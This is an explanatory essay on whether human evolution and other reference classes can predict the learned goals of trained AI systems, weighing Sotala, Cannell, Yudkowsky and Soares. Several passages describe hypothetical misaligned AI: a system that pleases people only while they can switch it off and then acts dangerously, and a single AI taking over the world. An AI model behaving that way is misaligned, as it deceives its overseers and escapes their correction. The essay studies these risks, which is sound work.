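# Humans, evolution and complex systems as guides to how future AI systems will behave

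## Reference classes, and what makes an analogy worth trusting

Nobody can yet observe future AI systems, so people predict their behaviour by comparing them with something else. Engineers mostly compare them with today's systems and extend the trends. Some philosophers compare them with an ideal agent that pursues its goal without error. Other researchers compare them with things that already learn, adapt or pursue goals, such as humans, evolution, economies and ecosystems. A *reference class* is a set of known cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls such a class an *anchor* in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022).

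The comparisons often lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks of a future AI system as a kind of person may expect it to absorb the values it was raised with, while someone who compares its development to evolution may expect it to end up with goals its developers never chose. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced animals that care about food, sex and status. To judge between such predictions, we need to know something about how developers make these systems and when a prediction about one kind of thing can be applied to another.

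### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Developers start with random parameters, so the first predictions are useless. They then run the network over an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans, and at each point compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is close to zero when the probability was near one and large when the probability was near zero.

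Calculus shows, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the error. *Gradient descent* changes every parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats the procedure on the next batch of text:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the error on the current batch, ∇L for the slope of that error with respect to each parameter, and η for a small step size. The network learns whatever lowers the error, including grammar and geography that nobody wrote into it.

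The model produced by this stage continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. The next step is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers or works through a task such as repairing a program, and each attempt gets a score called the *reward*. The score may come from a second network that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as running the repaired program's tests. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward here is just a number used to calculate the update, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to receive it as a treat or enjoy it, as the everyday word would suggest.

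Prediction error and reward are both examples of a *training criterion*, the measure that determines what a training or selection process keeps or changes. The criterion applies to what the network does during training, but it doesn't determine how the network does it or what the network will do in circumstances that training never included. Two students can get the same mark on a mock exam, one by understanding the subject and the other by memorising past papers, and the difference appears only when the questions change. A system's *learned goal* is what it actually pursues after training, if it pursues anything, and this may or may not match the criterion. Most of the comparisons with people and with evolution are attempts to predict how much, and in what ways, the learned goal will differ from the criterion.

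### Where trends run out

Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, argued that models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks can change quickly and come to look quite different. That would make the obvious reference class, the last few models, a less reliable guide to the next one. Steinhardt (2022) makes the case more fully in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, drawing on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when there is enough of it, packed densely. Steinhardt uses *emergence* for qualitative changes that come from an increase in scale, whether sudden or gradual.

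Some of the examples come from language models. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its input, although it hadn't been explicitly trained to do so. In translation from a few examples, versions with 100 million parameters scored about 5 on a standard scale, and versions with 400 million scored about 25. In a stranger case, called "grokking", researchers trained small networks on artificially generated logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks solved every problem in the training set but almost none outside it. Around step 100,000, their score on unseen problems rose sharply, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. Anyone extrapolating from the first 10,000 steps would have predicted that the networks would never learn to solve unseen problems.

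Steinhardt concludes that pure extrapolation undermines itself, since one visible trend is that trends keep breaking. The evidence for this claim is weak, because it is a list of only four shifts, which Steinhardt concedes probably suffers from selection and recency bias. Some jumps also look sharp partly because of how they were measured, since an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look sudden. But the argument for anchors requires only the weaker point that a curve tracking translation scores, however smooth, contains no information about a behaviour nobody has yet thought to measure.

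Steinhardt still considers current systems a good place to start. Humans are a useful supplement, because sufficiently advanced models will presumably acquire abilities that people have and present models lack. Another anchor is the ideal optimizer, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the planet into paperclip factories. This anchor can reveal dangers that the other two miss. But it ignores nearly everything known about neural networks, including their tendency to generalise in natural ways and the smoothness of their training. Steinhardt thinks this makes researchers who rely on it too pessimistic. Steinhardt also lists non-human animals, evolution and the economy, but most wants people to study complex systems, in which many interacting parts adjust to one another and to outside pressure.

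Steinhardt gives little weight to reference classes with only one member. Humanity is a single data point and gets a rough weight of 0.3, while complex systems supply many and get 3. Intuitions about human behaviour also affect how people think about any intelligent agent, so they probably give the human case too much weight before anyone argues for it.

A larger reference class is not always better, though. A class gains members by loosening the standard of likeness, and what a coral reef has in common with a stock exchange may be too general to predict much about a chatbot. One case is also sometimes enough. A chemist who melts one pure sample of a compound can confidently predict the temperature at which the next will melt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright for the requirement that the experimenter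 control the materials and know the relevant background. Human evolution meets neither requirement. Part of the problem with relying on it alone is therefore that we don't know which of its features mattered, and more cases can help us find out.

### What carries a prediction across

An argument by analogy starts from a *source* and a *target* that share some known features. The source has a further feature, and the conclusion is that the target has it too. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets may well have inhabitants, because like the Earth they circle the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Known similarities make up what John Maynard Keynes had earlier called the *positive analogy*, and known differences make up the *negative analogy*. Features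 of the source that have not yet been established or ruled out in the target form the *neutral analogy*, and the predicted feature is always one of these.

Counting similarities does not show whether an analogy's prediction is reliable. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, but many resemblances are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that congruent line segments do too.

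Hesse therefore looked at the relations within each column. In Reid's case, this means asking whether having a moon helps support life on Earth. Hesse required a causal relation between the shared features and the predicted one, and she rejected an analogy once the target turned out to lack an essential feature of the source. For example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. In her view, that analogy was no longer acceptable once they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

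Taken strictly, the causal requirement excludes too much. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, although no known cause connected this property to the other twelve. Analogies in mathematics involve no causes at all. Paul Bartha's looser version, from 2010, requires a clear causal, mathematical or functional link in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. When the prediction rests on a cause, as predictions about AI behaviour nearly always do, the test is whether that cause carries over to the target.

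Most similarities don't support an analogy, because they have no link to the trait being inferred. Suppose someone argues that neural networks will crave status as people do, because brains and networks both consist of many simple connected units. The similarity is real, but the argument also depends on a link, in people, between having such units and craving status. If the craving comes from a history of life in small groups, the similarity doesn't support the conclusion. A closer match can even make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Antarctica is more like present-day Mars than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

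Bartha argues that passing his test makes an analogy's conclusion plausible enough to investigate, but he doesn't assign that conclusion a probability. An argument from evolution to AI might pass the test and still leave open whether the chance of a mismatch is 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

John Norton doubts that there is a general test for analogies. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) summarises his view that a local fact, rather than a formal schema, supports each analogical inference. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains from points of light beyond the edge of its sunlit part, and the supporting fact was that shadows form in the same way on the moon as on Earth. Norton seems right about where the support comes from, but his account helps less when it is unclear whether two systems share a mechanism, as it usually is with brains, genomes and neural networks.

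### One case, many classes

Even a sound analogy may be one of several that support different predictions. An insurer who wants to know whether a particular man will live to eighty can place him among smokers, marathon runners or people whose parents died young. He belongs to all three classes, and each has its own death rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Forecasts about the first AI systems of a new kind look much more like the individual case. Such a system would belong to several classes, as a product of gradient descent, a product of human writing, a piece of commercial software and perhaps a goal-directed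 agent.

Steinhardt's response follows the practice of successful forecasters, who consult many reference classes and average them. This guards against fixating on one class, but somebody still has to decide which classes to include and how much weight to give each.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Let the question be whether a process that shapes a system by some criterion will yield a system with a different goal. Let the only case on record be human evolution, in which selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness* (an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and those of relatives) and people came to pursue other things. How likely is a mismatch next time? Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, whose history Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces, gives an answer. If something has happened on all m occasions so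 far, the probability that it will happen on the next is

(m + 1) / (m + 2)

With m = 1 this is 2/3. To derive it, treat the true rate of mismatches, p, as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and average over the possibilities in the light of m mismatches in a row. With both integrals running from 0 to 1,

∫pᵐ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pᵐdp = [1/(m + 2)] ÷ [1/(m + 1)] = (m + 1)/(m + 2)

With no cases at all, the rule gives 1/2, and counting human evolution as one mismatch raises the estimate to 2/3. That result depends mostly on the starting assumption. The philosopher W. E. Johnson later found a more general rule. For one mismatch in one case, it gives (1 + k)/(1 + 2k), where k can be any positive number, and k = 1 gives Laplace's answer. Someone confident beforehand that mismatches occur about half the time might choose k = 10 and get 52 per cent. Someone who expects such processes to miss either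 nearly always or hardly ever might choose k = 0.1 and get 92 per cent.

The other assumption, which matters more, is that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a sequence of results doesn't depend on their order, as with balls drawn from an urn. Someone can treat the next trained network as another ball from the same urn if they think gradient descent resembles natural selection in the ways that shape goals. People who think the two processes differ in those ways will consider the 2/3 irrelevant, and the formula can't settle the disagreement because it assumes the cases are exchangeable.

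Laplace used a count of 1,826,213 recorded days to compute odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who knows the principle that governs days and seasons. His rule suits an observer who has only a count. Researchers know a good deal about how training works and can train new networks to see how they behave, so the argument should not rely much on a single case.

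### Four questions to ask of any analogy

1. What corresponds to what? In the comparison with evolution, a trained network might stand for an organism, a genome or a species, and a training run might stand for the history of a lineage or for one animal's life. Different pairings lead to different predictions, and an author who changes pairing halfway through can prove almost anything.

2. Which cause carries over? The argument should name the thing that produced the feature in the source, and give some reason to expect it in the target.

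3. How many independent cases are there? Eight billion people are one species with one evolutionary past. Other animals add something, though they share ancestors and a mechanism of change. Steinhardt's anchors overlap too: economies are themselves complex systems, so when the two classes agree, part of the evidence is the same evidence twice. And a hundred models that learned from much the same text by much the same method amount to far fewer than a hundred trials.

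4. What would count against it? In the 1930s the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl as only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans could have proved him wrong at any stage. Nineteenth-century physicists who thought of atoms as tuning forks had a worse time of it. They searched the light from atoms for the patterns of a vibrating fork, and the analogy guided their work for many years until quantum theory supplied an entirely different explanation.

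## The argument from evolution: humans do not pursue genetic fitness

People who expect AI systems to acquire goals their developers never chose often cite human evolution. Much of the disagreement about this comparison is about biology, so this section starts with the biology.

### What natural selection favours

Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Biologists measure a variant's *fitness* by the average number of offspring its carriers contribute to the next generation. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives the example of peppered moths. A light moth has 300 offspring, of which 1 per cent survive to breed, so its fitness is 3. In a city blackened by soot, a gene for dark colouring raises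 survival to 1.33 per cent and fitness to 4. If the two types start out equally common, after seven generations there are about 7.5 dark moths, or (4/3)⁷, for every light one, and dark moths make up almost 90 per cent of the population. The number of light moths also triples every generation, but their share of the population falls, and biologists call this change in shares selection.

Counting an individual's own offspring misses something, though. Worker honeybees rarely reproduce, and the genes that make them work persist because the queen they feed passes on copies. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. Let c be the number of offspring the helper gives up and b the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result. Let r be their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor,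 which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The gene spreads when

r·b > c

This follows from counting copies of the gene. Each offspring of a carrier has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene, so giving up c offspring loses c/2 copies on average. The relative carries the gene with probability r, so b extra offspring add r·b/2 copies on average. The gene therefore gains when r·b exceeds c. Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of its own to help its full sister raise five more than she could alone. Then r·b is 2.5, which exceeds 2, and the helping gene gains. For a half-sister, r·b is 1.25 and the gene loses, although the total number of chicks rises by three in both cases.

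An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is the number of offspring it would have had without anyone's help, plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness (r). Birds don't calculate this. A bird may just feed whatever it grew up beside, which in most nests means its siblings.

### Carrying out adaptations

In the 1980s some biologists treated animals as if they calculated how to maximize their fitness. Robin Dunbar suggested that the varied social strategies within a species might all express a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990), the founders of evolutionary psychology, rejected that view in *The Past Explains the Present*. They argued that selection in past generations built an organism's mechanisms, and that present conditions came too late to shape them. When behaviour serves fitness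 today, it does so because present conditions resemble past ones in the respects those mechanisms depend on. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, likewise held that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past.

Tooby and Cosmides also explained why the mistake is easy to make. Evolution contains feedback loops that look a little like goal-seeking, and minds contain mechanisms that actually seek goals. People confuse the two and conclude that evolution's "goal" must also be the organism's goal. Tooby and Cosmides accepted this picture as a heuristic for biologists, as long as everyone remembered it was a metaphor.

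Their best-known statement of the alternative is in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992): "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste. People who eat too many calories still like fat and sugar, because that liking evolved when calories were scarce. If taste buds tracked fitness, someone whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

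Human brains can now reason about genetic fitness, but they don't simply want it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed why, pointing out that people first conceived of natural selection less than two centuries ago. Before that, no brain could have used the goal of spreading its genes, whereas hunger and lust worked without any understanding of evolution.

### The argument and its two conclusions

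With this background, the argument runs as follows.

1. Selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness over a very long run of generations.

2. The humans it produced want food, sex, status and love. These went along with fitness in ancestral conditions, but people do not want fitness itself.

3. When people gained new options, contraception above all, the pursuit of these wants stopped serving fitness.

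4. So training a system on X need not produce a system that wants X, and its behaviour may part from X once it has options that training never included.

In the terms used so far, fitness is the training criterion. Sex and sweetness are *proxies*, things that correlated with the criterion during training but may not later.

The best-known versions come from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Sotala quotes at length, emphasises that human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness long after the adoption of farming, in one fast burst of technology, when many of the conditions that had kept the two in line failed together. If so, a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of later behaviour. Soares's essay on the "sharp left turn", from the same year, adds that a system's abilities may extend to new situations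 when its good conduct does not. For example, people eventually became able to reason about fitness but did not start eating or having sex for its sake.

The fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to the online *Resources for Chapter 4*, one question it covers is why training an AI to be helpful wouldn't remove the wrong wants. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says the chapter uses evolution to warn against the intuition that selecting for friendly responses yields friendly AIs. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. He said the gap between what humans pursued and what had helped them in the "training environment" was small until technology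 made it large.

In the discussion below the post, Sotala accepts a weak version of this argument but rejects a strong one. In the weak version, the purpose a behaviour served while a process was shaping it doesn't determine what the behaviour does later, so a trained system may drift from its intended goal by some unknown amount. In the strong version, human history gives good reason to expect the system to drift so far that the intended goal becomes practically unrecognisable.

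One real case of mismatch is enough for the weak conclusion, because it refutes the claim that selecting for X always produces something that wants X. The strong conclusion requires evidence about how far goals usually diverge and how much harm the divergence does. Even if we accept its assumptions, the 2/3 estimate from Laplace's rule is only of how often mismatches occur, not how large they are.

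Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This is because two things that agree over an ordinary range tend to diverge when somebody searches hard for the extreme of one. Among wild fruits, the sweeter is often the more nourishing, but the sweetest substances chemists have made contain almost no usable energy. Human evolution can't establish whether an AI would search that hard.

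### Is fitness a single target?

Sotala mainly objects to the first premise. Selection acts on particular traits, and the favoured traits keep changing. Dark colouring spread among English moths when factories blackened the cities, and light colouring returned when the air cleared. In some bacteria, the favoured traits change in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and spreads. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. These have no defence against the toxin, so a strain that makes both can spread again.

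Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. In a textbook example that Sotala borrows, some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours to death. This gives them an advantage while trees are rare. Once all the bushes have become trees, they shade one another, put much of their energy into wood and bear less fruit than their ancestors did.

Sotala concludes that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and is not itself a trait being selected for. On this view, AI training should be compared with selection for a specific trait, such as caring about one's offspring, which people still do. Since developers can hold their criterion constant, Sotala thinks AI systems might stick to it better than humans, who ended up with a mixture of competing drives.

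A commenter on the post replied that the traits are not selected at random. Dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, so the criterion of survival and reproduction stays constant while the colour changes. The commenter compared this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A tactic that wins against weak opponents early in training stops earning reward once the opponents learn to counter it, although the aim of the game stays the same. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

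The commenter seems right about the first premise. The bacteria that spread at each stage all left more descendants than their rivals. But fitness is constant across the stages only because it is so abstract. Whatever spreads counts as fit, and no animal could have had that as its aim in any usable form. A criterion such as "repair this program so that the tests pass" is much narrower. If developers want something more like looking after an infant than like spreading genes, the human record is fairly encouraging. Sotala's hopeful reading assumes this, though, and so assumes that training a system on human values would make it care about those values rather than about something that usually accompanied a good score.

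### What people want

For the second premise, Soares relies on thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates where to find safe places with plenty of food, and leads you to them better than the feeling did. In another, someone offers to kill you now and rebuild your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Anyone whose deepest aim was genetic fitness should find the second offer close to the best they could ever receive, but most people would be appalled by it. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving children who exchanged their DNA for silicon. If they wouldn't, they love the child regardless of its genome.

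Soares admits that odd-looking tastes do not prove a loss of fitness. If some small change to human psychology would greatly increase the number of our descendants, selection would probably have produced it already. The thought experiments show what people value, but not how much those values reduced fitness in ancestral conditions.

The usual list of proxies leaves out the desire for children, which is the most awkward one for the argument. Sotala distinguishes the desire for sex from the desire to have children and from the desire to look after them, including other people's. The desire for sex was never enough to pass on genes, because a newborn dies within days unless somebody wants to keep it alive. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78 per cent either had children or wanted them. Jacob Cannell makes a similar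 point about history in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), asking what else drove the nobility of old, with their talk of bloodlines and legacies.

The desire for children is much closer to genetic fitness than the liking for doughnuts is, but it is still a proxy. *State of World Population 2025* (People's Archive of Rural India, 2025) reports that in a UN Population Fund (UNFPA) survey of some 14,000 adults in 14 countries, the most common number of children wanted was two. Anyone trying to maximise their descendants would want more if they could afford them. And a man whose chief aim was to spread his genes would pay a sperm bank to accept his donations, whereas American sperm banks have to pay donors.

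Most people regularly trade away fitness for sleep, money, travel or a career, without feeling that they are betraying their deepest purpose. Soares is right about this, and Sotala doesn't really deny it. They disagree about how to interpret the fact that children are still a large part of what people want.

### How new is the gap?

The third premise is that new options led humans away from genetic fitness. Contraception, the usual example, is a weak one because people have long had ways to limit family size. Cannell notes that people used forms of the condom at least 5,000 years ago. Sotala adds that foragers have always had the option of infanticide, and quotes anthropological work on how common it could be. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents killed about one child in five. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central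 Brazil allowed three children per family.

Family size also depended on economic conditions. Foragers who have to carry small children from camp to camp tend to want few of them, while farmers can put children to work. Sotala suggests that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism still works much as it always did. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that wealth is returning modern people to forager habits. If so, small families are an old response to familiar conditions rather than a failure of the mechanism.

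That would be more convincing if birth rates had only returned to forager levels. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a global fertility rate of 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries are below 2.1, the level at which a population holds steady in the long run without migration. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate has reached a record low of 1.6.

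Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) explains. The United Nations' figure for current fertility is only slightly higher, at 2.25. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also find that most of the fall has come outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, so small families can't be just a preference of rich people.

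Some people want more children than they can have. This explains part of the decline in fertility, but maybe not a large part. UN News (2025) reports that UNFPA blames social and economic pressures for the decline, and that 39 per cent of those in its survey cited economic barriers. In the same survey, however, 11 per cent of adults of reproductive age expected fewer children than they wanted, and 7 per cent expected more.

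Falling birth rates can mislead as evidence about fitness, however. For most of prehistory the human population barely grew, so the average woman must have had about two children who lived to become parents, however many she bore. By that measure, a modern couple with two children does about as well as its ancestors. The couple falls short only compared with what it could do, since many families now have the food and medicine to raise six or eight children but mostly use their resources for other things.

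This supports the third premise in a revised form. The gap between human wants and genetic fitness existed before contraception, but wealth and technology gave people more choices, and their old wants led them to choose options that did little for fitness. The commenter who answered Sotala described this as drives staying the same while their consequences change. By the same logic, an AI might please people while they can switch it off because pleasing them serves some other want. Once they can't, its conduct could become dangerous even if that want stayed the same.

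Human abilities grew enormously over thousands of years, yet people went on wanting recognisably the same things, which is some reason to expect learned goals to be stable. That stability would help if training gives an AI system the goals its developers intended. But if the system learns a proxy for those goals, greater ability won't necessarily correct the error, just as learning about evolution didn't make people want genetic fitness.

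### Counting people and counting genes

Cannell argues that humans should be judged by their score on genetic fitness, not by their motives. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. There were 8.2 billion people in 2024. He also argues that if intelligence regularly led species to abandon reproduction, we should find traces of clever animals that went extinct at about the point where they developed technology, such as the ruined cities of an earlier species of elephant, but no one has found any.

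The absence of ruins is weaker evidence than it seems, because as far as anyone knows only one species has reached the threshold. It would be strong evidence if many species had reached it and all had flourished. Cannell concedes the related problem that we could not be here to discuss the question if our own lineage had failed.

A deeper objection is that selection does not favour large populations as such. A commenter on the post, TekhneMakre, imagined a gene A whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy of which slightly lowers the reproduction of every member of the species. Gene B has the opposite effects. A takes over and B disappears, even if A drives the species to extinction.

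As an invented example, suppose that each animal reproduces alone and that non-carriers have 1 − 0.3p surviving offspring each, where p is the share of the population that carries A. Carriers always have 10 per cent more. When A is very rare, the population is steady and carriers have about 1.1 offspring each. Because carriers always have more offspring, their share climbs towards 100 per cent. By then each animal leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 offspring, and the population shrinks by almost a quarter every generation. Selection favours A throughout, even though its spread reduces total numbers from the start. Yudkowsky's essays on Read the Sequences make the same point, describing the signature of natural selection as a gene that rises from a tiny share of the gene pool to nearly all of it.

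Cannell replied that groups and species also compete, which keeps a gene like A in check, and that the choice of measure hardly matters because humans score well on any reasonable one. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all selection pressure comes from competition within a gene pool. He also objected that defining a search's goal as whatever it happened to produce makes failure impossible.

TekhneMakre has the stronger argument about biology. Selection depends on a gene's share of the population, and the share of a gene that every human carries stayed at 100 per cent as the population grew from a few million to 8.2 billion. Yet Cannell's measure may be closer to what people care about when they build AI. People who hire a nurse don't usually insist that concern for patients outweigh every other motive, so long as the patients do well. If an AI with partly mismatched motives can serve its developer's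 aims as well as growth to 8.2 billion people would serve a process aimed at increasing the human population, the mismatch is tolerable.

### Three meanings of success

Whether evolution succeeded with humans therefore depends on how success is defined. Evolution did not make humans want genetic fitness, though most do want children. The species has still done extraordinarily well as measured by the number of descendants so far, even though many people have far fewer children than they could raise.

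If the test is survival under future technology, the outcome is still unknown. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, then a slow decline that becomes fast. Selection might eventually reverse the decline, since people who want children for their own sake will leave more descendants than people who only want sex. One of Cannell's commenters calls natural selection error-correcting for this reason, but another doubts that it can keep up with cultures that change within a generation. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find no sign of a correction yet, as lifetime births per woman have not rebounded where they have fallen low.

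Future technology could widen the gap between human motives and genetic fitness much further. If people could move their minds into machines and raise children there, human DNA might disappear while nearly everything people had loved continued. People might instead settle other planets and increase the number of human genomes a thousandfold. Present motives are almost the only clue to which they would choose, which is the best reason to care about motives even when humans are reproducing successfully.

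If developers can inspect and retrain a chatbot, its present behaviour may be enough to judge it by. A system that they might one day be unable to correct is harder to judge. Cannell has conceded that the comparison with a whole species would fail in that case, because the different wants of billions of people partly average out. A single AI that suddenly took over the world would be more like one medieval human who gained control of the world by magic. Cannell put the chance that such a world would still score well on genetic fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent.

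## How natural selection differs from gradient descent

Some critics accept all the claims about humans in the argument from evolution but deny that the argument applies to AI. They usually argue that natural selection and gradient descent work differently, and that the differences explain why people do not want genetic fitness. To judge this, we need to follow one step of each process.

### One generation and one update

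Animal breeders predict the effect of a generation of selection with the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the animals that breed and that of the whole population. R, the response, is how far the next generation's average moves. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. Suppose a herd averages 20 litres of milk a day, the farmer breeds only from cows that average 26 and bulls of equal merit, and h² is 0.3. Then R is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 litres, so the daughters should average 21.8. The rest of the mothers' advantage came from things like good feed, which daughters don't inherit.

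Selection in the wild can be much slower. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* describes a population of red deer in which females that calved earlier left more offspring. The selection differential was 1.37 days towards earlier calving and the heritability was 0.17, which predicts a shift of about a quarter of a day per generation, or a day and a half over the 45 years of the study. Experimenters can also estimate heritability from the observed response to selection. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* describes ten generations of selection on a small plant, with control populations for comparison. The slope of the accumulated response against the accumulated selection gives the heritability.

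A training step, θ ← θ − η∇L, adjusts every parameter at once, each according to its own effect on the error. Suppose the error rises by 2 for each unit increase in one parameter and falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in another. With a step size of 0.01, the update lowers the first parameter by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.001. A deer's breeding success, by contrast, is one number for the whole animal, with no record of which genes helped.

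The two formulas are closer than they look, though. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande put the breeder's equation into a form that covers many traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait, and β is the slope of (log) average fitness with respect to those averages. G is a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together. So selection also follows a slope, but G can change its direction. A trait with no heritable variation doesn't change, however useful a change would be, and a useless trait can change because it shares genes with a useful one. Gradient descent doesn't need existing variation, although correcting one behaviour can still disturb others that depend on the same parameters.

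### How much information a step carries

Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* estimates how much selection can do in bits, where one bit halves a set of possibilities. If a mother has 16 offspring and only two live to breed, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. For mammals, the essay suggests a limit of roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a lower limit from 1995, typically "a small fraction of a bit per generation" for the genetic information expressed in some part of an organism.

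In 1999 the physicist David MacKay showed that a population gains about 1 bit of information per generation through mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits when sexual reproduction also shuffles the parents' genes (recombination). Here G is the size of the genome in bits.

A simplified model shows where the square root comes from. A genome has G sites, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. If half the sites are good and recombination has mixed them thoroughly, fitness has a standard deviation of √G/2 across individuals. Breeding from the fittest half raises average fitness by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. With 100 million sites, that is about 4,000 more good sites per genome in one generation. Mutation alone changes a few sites per birth, so the fittest half of the offspring are only slightly better than the rest.

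Yudkowsky later added that a simulation had not matched the essay's limit. MacKay and Worden also count somewhat different things, since MacKay measures progress towards a perfect genome. Citing "one bit per generation" as a law of nature therefore overstates what biologists know.

When a language model learns to predict text, the data limit how much information it can gain. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/8, that token carries 3 bits the model didn't have. A batch of a million such tokens carries up to 3 million bits, though much of this is noise that no model could predict. Reinforcement learning supplies far less. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, and only 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a hundred tries. The information from a single scored attempt is therefore closer to what natural selection supplies in one generation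 of mammals than to what a page of text supplies. But developers can score thousands of attempts per update, and the algorithm can still calculate how each parameter affected each token the model wrote.

### What each process changes

Selection changes genes, and genes only help to build a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each connection. It supplies a growth plan and some innate signals that guide learning, and the brain gets most of its detailed wiring from experience.

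Gradient descent directly changes a network's connections. If a network gives a rude answer during training, the update adjusts the parameters that produced the rudeness. The nearest thing to a genome in AI development is the network's design together with its learning rule. To imitate evolution, developers would have to train many networks from scratch, adjust the design slightly in favour of those that did best, delete all the networks and start again.

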